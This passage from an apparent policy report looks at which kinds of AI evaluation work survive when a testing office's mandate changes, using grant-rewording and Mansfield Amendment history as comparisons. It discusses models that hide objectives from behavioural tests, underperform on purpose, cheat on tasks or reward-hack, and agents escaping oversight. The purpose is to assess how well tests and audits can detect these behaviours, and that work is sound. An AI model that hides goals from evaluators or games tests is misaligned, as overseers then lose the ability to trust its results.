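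After the committee vote, the bill needed to pass the full House and the Senate. It had not taken effect by November, and the center still had the name that resulted from Trump's order and the same $10 million.

The clearinghouse is the most ambitious of the three. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. They therefore want the government to oversee private auditors instead of relying on an agency to do all the testing. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers who choose to take part, and assign an auditor to each audit.

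Assignment matters because a developer who can shop around will tend to find a lenient auditor. To take invented numbers, suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of five auditors independently has an 80% chance of finding it. If the clearinghouse assigns one at random, the fault escapes notice 20% of the time. If the developer can get a preliminary opinion from all five and hire the most favourable, the chance that at least one misses the fault is

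1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

This part of the proposal would work whether the fault was a security hole or a tendency to deceive. It also addresses the problem of targets, because the auditors would examine the models of whichever companies joined, including American ones.

The optional fee is the weak point, because a developer with something to hide could stay out unless buyers, insurers or state laws made an audit worth having. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which would give large developers a reason to join. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president who could redirect the center could probably pressure the clearinghouse too. But a dozen auditing firms would be harder to silence than one small office, particularly if the rules required each firm to publish at least a summary.

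Accrediting auditors would also require testing them. If a firm finds no deception in a model, the model may be honest or the firm's test may be poor, and the clearinghouse would have to determine which. It could give every applicant a model with a known fault, as NIST did with trojaned models, and see which applicants find it. The center has the expertise to prepare such models, and the work would fit easily within a measurement mandate.

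## Which research agendas survive a change of stated purpose

American scientists have had to justify existing work on new grounds before. In 1969 Congress told the Pentagon to fund only research with a military use, and after 2017 many climate researchers stopped writing "climate change" in their grant summaries. Later studies of what happened to the research help predict which kinds of AI testing will last in an office that no longer has safety as its purpose.

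### What changes when scientists reword a grant

In 2017 the number of National Science Foundation (NSF) grants with "climate change" in the public summary fell by 40%, according to WBUR's *Climate Scientists Watch Their Words, Hoping To Stave Off Funding Cuts*. "Extreme weather" became slightly more common. Four researchers told NPR that they had removed the term "climate change" or advised students who had. Inside Climate News' *Energy Dept. Asks Scientists to Remove ‘Climate Change’ from Grant Proposal* reported that two scientists who were asked to take the term out of a summary about carbon in salt marshes said this wouldn't change how they did the research.

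These accounts suggest that only the words changed, but they come from the scientists themselves, and counting words can't distinguish a reworded grant from one that was never approved. The environmental news outlet Grist found that NSF grants mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, a drop of 83%. Part of the drop occurred because NSF approved fewer climate grants. Ethan Roberts, a technician at the Agriculture Department, also described a change of focus among colleagues who study how weather affects a soybean disease. They now write about the disease under certain conditions instead of the conditions that cause it, which is a slightly different question, though the work may still benefit farmers.

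For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) surveyed researchers after members of Congress and activists attacked their grants in 2003, mostly for studying sexual behaviour. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) defended every grant and cancelled none. Even so, 51% of the 82 who replied said they now kept "red flag" words out of titles and summaries, and 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. About half of those contacted didn't reply, so the true shares could be quite different.

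*Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence on content because it followed the same projects from one year to the next. In 2025 NIH told its staff to have diversity language removed from awards that didn't support diversity activities. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group. The edits also changed the stated aims, exposures, outcomes or interventions concerning that group in 49 projects, and changed only the wording in 20.

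The research itself may have changed less than the summaries. Projects that dropped a group's name from the summary registered new clinical trials naming that group about as often as projects with unchanged summaries (6.4% and 6.2%). But trials take years to plan, so it is too early to be confident.

Xie and colleagues distinguish officials who object to words from officials who object to a subject. After controlling for the number of listed words in each award, they found that awards naming Black populations were no more likely than others to be terminated, but awards naming sexual and gender minorities were 37.8 percentage points more likely. NIH may later have reinstated many of the awards naming sexual and gender minorities, but using synonyms would not have helped the researchers at the time.

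Pressure can also change the work of people whom no official has contacted. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, studied economists after newspapers published lists of words the US government had flagged. At universities that relied heavily on federal money, the share of papers using flagged words about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to other American universities. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned those topics. The fall also extended to papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, which points to self-censorship.

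### The Mansfield Amendment

Senator Mike Mansfield thought universities depended too much on the military. He objected that the Pentagon would spend $311 million on academic research in fiscal year 1970, more than the National Science Foundation's $277 million, according to figures reported by the American Institute of Physics. His amendment barred the Pentagon from funding any project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

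GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434, or 6.6%. The disqualified projects that had money from that year's budget accounted for about 2% of it. The loss was larger than that, since many of the projects would have received money in later years.

Nobody at the Pentagon defined the law's key words. The Navy's first reviewers disqualified five of 200 physics projects, while its final reviewers disqualified 47. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of the 28 projects that its field offices had rejected. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, read the law broadly and disqualified nothing, though GAO had doubts about several projects, including $9.6 million for computer tools in behavioural science. Evaluators therefore have good reason to worry about how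 their superiors will read "demonstrable risks".

Reviewers often rejected a project because the problem wasn't unique to the military or because a civilian agency was responsible for it. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of tooth decay. GAO's *Need to Strengthen Management Control Over the Basic Research Program* reports that the Air Force gave up work on a better rabies vaccine, which it thought a civilian disease center should do. The Air Force even disqualified studies of birds colliding with aircraft. Alignment testing could disappear in the same way if each office assumed that companies, universities or another agency was already doing it.

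At Stanford, the amendment seems to have changed the paperwork more than the research. Glantz and Albers examined all 111 of the university's Pentagon contracts active in February 1971 in *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (1974). Officials had begun to write out each contract's military relevance more carefully, but most of the contracts predated the amendment and already had a military use. Glantz and Albers studied only one university, and because they looked after the review, they would have missed projects that had already ended.

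The loss of money did much more damage. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) reports that military funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. Early-career scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities. The country trained fewer PhDs, and fewer of them entered the defense industry. The amendment was only one part of the political pressure that caused the cuts. This suggests that, for AI testing, changes in funding deserve at least as much attention as changes in vocabulary.

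### Forman, Kevles and the direction of physics

The military provided 96% of the money for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to Paul Forman's figures in *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020). Forman, a historian, argued that this money turned physics towards techniques and devices the military could use, while physicists still believed they chose their own problems. The historian Stuart Leslie similarly wrote that in many disciplines "the military set the paradigm for postwar American science" (quoted in *Science policy and the Cold War*, 2017).

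Daniel Kevles disagreed that military money had diverted physics from some truer course, since nobody can say what that course would have been. In *Cold war and hot physics*, he points out that physics flourished under military patronage, in particle physics as well as in fields closer to weapons, such as microelectronics. According to a review in Berfrois, historians were still arguing about Forman's word "distorting" decades later.

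The two positions can be reconciled, because a sponsor can change what a field studies by choosing among proposals, without asking any researcher to change topic. Suppose physicists send the Pentagon 100 proposals, half of them with a clear military use. It has money for 20 and picks 18 from that half. Every funded physicist is working on a problem they chose, yet 90% of the funded research has a military use. Glantz and Albers found a similar pattern at Stanford. The Pentagon received four to ten times as many proposals as it could fund, so it rarely had to ask anyone to change topic.

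An AI testing office can drift in the same way. Each evaluator may run an honest test of their own design while the office as a whole runs many tests for hacking and very few for deception. To notice this, an outsider has to look at which proposals the office turned down as well as the quality of the tests it ran.

### Four questions to ask about a line of research

These cases, together with the record of the AI institutes, suggest four questions:

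- Does the sponsor need the number anyway?
- Can testers measure the property without a disputed standard of good behaviour?
- Is the result still useful if the model turns out to be well aligned?
- Can the office publish it?

A research agenda is best protected when its sponsor needs the work, as face recognition testing showed. A disputed standard makes work easier to attack and its results harder to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that two attack success rates are comparable only if testers mean the same thing by success and measure it well. For instance, a rate that counts the best of many attempts can't be compared with one from a single attempt. The agreed definition must also be valid. If testers agreed to count every answer containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful, the rate would be precise but useless as a measure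 of harm.

When a model is well aligned, continued testing for deception depends on funders' patience. A test of chemistry knowledge produces useful results however well the model behaves, but a test for deception on an honest model produces zero year after year, and somebody in the budget office will eventually ask why it continues. Publication affects whether outsiders can check the work or build on it more than it affects whether the work happens.

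The table applies these questions to an office with a security or measurement mandate and no special commitment to alignment. "Observed" means a public programme supports the verdict, and "inferred" means the verdict is a prediction.

| Agenda | Sponsor needs it anyway? | Undisputed standard? | Useful if the model is aligned? | Publishable? | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse uplift | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Survives | Observed |
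| Agent hijacking | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Survives | Observed |
| Cheating detection | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Survives as a correction to scores | Observed |
| Evaluation awareness | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Survives where it affects capability scores | Inferred |
| Hidden triggers | Yes | Yes, if planted | Yes | Mostly | Survives | Observed |
| Interpretability | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Depends on separate funding | Inferred |
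| Sycophancy | Weakly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Survives as a test of accuracy | Inferred |
| Tendency to deceive | Partly | No | Little | Mostly | Needs committed staff | Observed in Britain, inferred for the US |
| Long-run loss of control | Weakly | No | Little | Partly | Most at risk | Inferred |
| Unequal treatment by language models | In some uses | Partly | Yes | Yes | Excluded by instruction | Observed |

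The four questions come partly from the same programmes that the table marks as observed, so their agreement with those rows is little evidence that they work. The inferred rows are a fairer test because they could turn out wrong. One limit of the questions is already clear in Britain, where the institute tests models for sabotage even though that work does badly on the questions. It can do so because it has staff who care about the subject and enough money to pay them.

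### Work that keeps its sponsor

Research on misuse uplift would survive a change of stated purpose because no security agency can ignore it. The usual measure, the ratio of how well people perform harmful tasks with a model to how well they perform without one, is also fairly uncontroversial, even though people disagree about how large a ratio is tolerable. Publishing the results is harder, though an office could release the overall ratio and withhold the laboratory steps.

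Hijacking tests avoid most disputes about good behaviour because everyone agrees that the attacker's instructions shouldn't count. Those disputes return when there is no attacker. Suppose a phone company tells its agent not to mention the cheapest plan, and a customer asks for it. Both the company and the customer have a legitimate claim on the agent, and a security laboratory has no obvious way to decide which one the agent should obey. This kind of conflict is at least as relevant to alignment as hijacking, but much less likely to be tested.

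Cheating detection survives because any testing office needs it to correct scores. Work on evaluation awareness is less secure. If a model recognises a chemistry test and tries its best, its score is still valid, so awareness matters to an office that measures only capability mainly when a model might underperform on purpose. How awareness changes a model's conduct is the more important question for alignment, but measuring this depends on someone wanting to know about conduct.

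Governments will sponsor research on hidden triggers as long as they fear sabotaged models. If the tester planted the trigger, the standard for judging results is also not in dispute, because the tester knows the correct answer.

Interpretability would be useful to almost everyone, but it is expensive and slow. The AI Action Plan gives DARPA the lead on it, and the center's 2027 budget request omits it. Most likely, it will survive as military research on predictable systems, and the center will use whatever methods result.

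### Sycophancy, deception and loss of control

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Part of this is easy to measure. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 factual questions correctly, and the tester then objects to every answer. If the model abandons 20 of its correct answers, it has given up 25% of them. The tester should also count how many wrong answers the model corrects, because otherwise a model that never changed an answer would score perfectly. A standards laboratory could run this as a robustness test without mentioning sycophancy. Whether a model praises a bad poem too warmly is a matter of taste, and research on that part of sycophancy would probably not survive a change of stated purpose.

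Deception also has easy cases, such as a model that reports running a test it never ran. But people may disagree about whether a shop's agent is being discreet or deceptive when it doesn't reveal its employer's lowest price. There is also a deeper problem that better definitions wouldn't solve.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examined 21 AI laws, guidelines and similar instruments. They argue that governments increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while testers mostly see only its behaviour. A model that hides an objective during the test leaves the same record as one that never had one. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for assessing bias and robustness and for showing that a capability is present.

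Their argument is right about proof, but a clean test can still be evidence. How much it tells us depends on how often a faulty model would pass. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes. After a pass, the chance becomes

0.1 × *h* ÷ (0.1 × *h* + 0.9)

where *h* is the probability that a model with a hidden objective passes.

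| Chance that a faulty model passes (*h*) | Chance of a hidden objective after a pass |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |

If a faulty model hides its objective 90% of the time, passing the test is only weak evidence that a model is sound. Nobody knows this rate, *h*, for a real model, and it probably rises as models get better at recognising tests, so Seth and Sankarapu are right to worry.

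Seth and Sankarapu want developers to give outside testers access to a model's internal activity as well. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, but they accept that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to close the gap alone. Independent testers don't usually have this access to American models, though the center could develop the method on the Chinese models it downloads.

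Research on long-run loss of control does worst on the four questions. No test this year can settle whether a much more capable system will escape oversight in five years, and a sponsor who wants a figure by the end of the budget year won't get one. Preparation for incidents, which the center has already written about with two security agencies, is the part most likely to survive. Forecasting and basic theory are less likely to survive.

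### Unequal treatment of groups

In March 2026, 18 civil rights and civil society organisations told NIST that its draft guide to benchmark testing gave too little help with discrimination. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on a trial in which the National Fair Housing Alliance used the guide to test whether language models steer home buyers of different races towards different houses. The alliance concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. Even a well-run test won't find discrimination if evaluators haven't chosen to measure it.

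The letter asks for tests of two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means different answers to otherwise identical requests. A tester can measure it by changing only the buyer's race and comparing the recommendations. Disparate impact means outcomes differ between groups even if nobody's race is mentioned. The difference is simple enough to measure, but people disagree about which differences are acceptable.

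This research does better on technical grounds than research on deception, but officials have still excluded it. The British institute's remit leaves out bias, and the White House told NIST to take diversity, equity and inclusion out of its risk framework. The four questions can be used to predict which work an office will neglect, but not whether officials will ban a topic.

The distinction that Xie and colleagues draw at NIH, between objections to a word and objections to a subject, applies here too. American officials seem to object to the subject of bias in language models, but they have mostly objected only to the word "safety", as the center still publishes guidance on AI agents that escape their operators' control. Rewording a research agenda will therefore probably help alignment researchers more than civil rights groups. Civil rights groups may have a better chance with buyers who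 need error rates for each demographic group, as border agencies do, or with the law that still directs NIST to support standards for testing bias.

### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

A benchmark can be called a safety benchmark and still measure little besides general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of several dozen models a capability score based on standard benchmarks, then checked how closely the models' scores on safety benchmarks followed it. Scores on many safety benchmarks followed it closely, including those on a popular test of truthfulness. Scores on tests of bias and jailbreak resistance followed it much less.

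The usual measure is a rank correlation. With *n* models, and *d* the difference between a model's rank on one test and its rank on the other,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank in the same order on a safety test as on a capability test, except that the top two are swapped. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A developer could expect a better result on that safety test just by training a larger model, and could advertise it as progress on safety.

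Studies of AI agents from 2025 and 2026 give a more mixed picture, though they didn't all calculate this correlation:

| Property | Relation to capability |
|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible tasks (2025) | More capable models generally cheated more |
| Cheating in British cyber tests (2026) | More capable models didn't cheat more |
| Resistance to hijacking (2026) | Only weakly related |
| Reliability on web research tasks (2026) | Hardly improved as accuracy rose |

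These tests measure how an agent behaves while it works, which seems harder to predict from its general ability. They are also more expensive than a list of questions with an answer key.

Question-and-answer benchmarks that track capability will survive almost any change of mandate, because they are cheap to run, easy to score and useful to a sponsor who wants to rank models. They also add the least information beyond the capability score. This is a problem for an office under pressure, which could cut its agent tests, keep these benchmarks and still publish a long table of scores labeled as safety results.

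A test whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful. If stronger models give fewer false medical answers, patients benefit whatever the cause. A low correlation, meanwhile, may only mean that the test is noisy. Readers should still be able to see the correlation. The center already has capability scores for 35 models, so it could publish the figure beside each new measure with little extra work.

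### Does reframing mislead the public?

Taxpayers and legislators have a right to know what an office does and why. If evaluators describe a study of deception as a study of score validity, legislators may not realise that the office is paying for work on deception, whether they want more of it or less.

The NIH case shows that rewording project summaries can make the public record misleading. NIH uses software to sort awards into spending categories based on the words in their descriptions, and reports the totals to Congress. Among continuing projects in its minority health category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries stopped naming a racial or ethnic group, although these projects kept their funding. In the awards that Xie and colleagues analysed, such projects accounted for about a fifth of the fall in the category's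 total. Anyone reading only the totals would mistake that part of the fall for a cut in research. A future count of federal spending on "AI safety" could be misleading in the same way.

Researchers also lose a shared vocabulary. Michael Dietze, a climate scientist at Boston University, told NPR that without one "we won't gather and work together". He still defended the NSF staff who advised people to avoid the term, because he thought they were trying to protect science in a hostile environment.

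One measurement can honestly serve several purposes, which is the best reply to the objection. In the early 1970s the Navy paid for a particle accelerator at Stanford that worked at extremely low temperatures. The physicists wanted its electron beam, while the Navy wanted to learn how to build large refrigerators for such temperatures, which could improve radar and electronic warfare. Neither side had to hide its purpose, and an assistant secretary explained the Navy's interest to the Senate in public.

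The Army described another Stanford contract less openly. Its file justified a study of semiconductors by citing their importance for night vision. The scientist in charge of the study objected that "absolutely no connection can be made" between the two. The Army's chief research scientist answered that basic research, like beauty, "is in the eye of the beholder". Both men may have been sincere, but a senator who read only the Army's description would have had a poor idea of what the study involved.

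AI evaluators can follow the Navy's example by stating every purpose in the same document. The center's study of cheating partly did this by connecting its findings to reward hacking. A report could give the corrected score for buyers and the rate of attempts for alignment researchers, and state what each one measures. Stating every purpose also guards against giving work a fashionable label that doesn't fit. An Agriculture Department scientist told Grist that a project on growing plants without soil had been labelled as climate research only to satisfy the Biden administration. The next administration cancelled the project because of that label.

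Openness about a project's purpose won't always save it, and some staff will be tempted to disclose less. They can check their own honesty by asking whether the office would still fund the work if the stated purpose were its only purpose. A hijacking test passes this check easily, because an agency that uses AI agents needs the result. A five-year study of whether models develop their own goals would fail it if presented as quality control for next month's benchmark scores.
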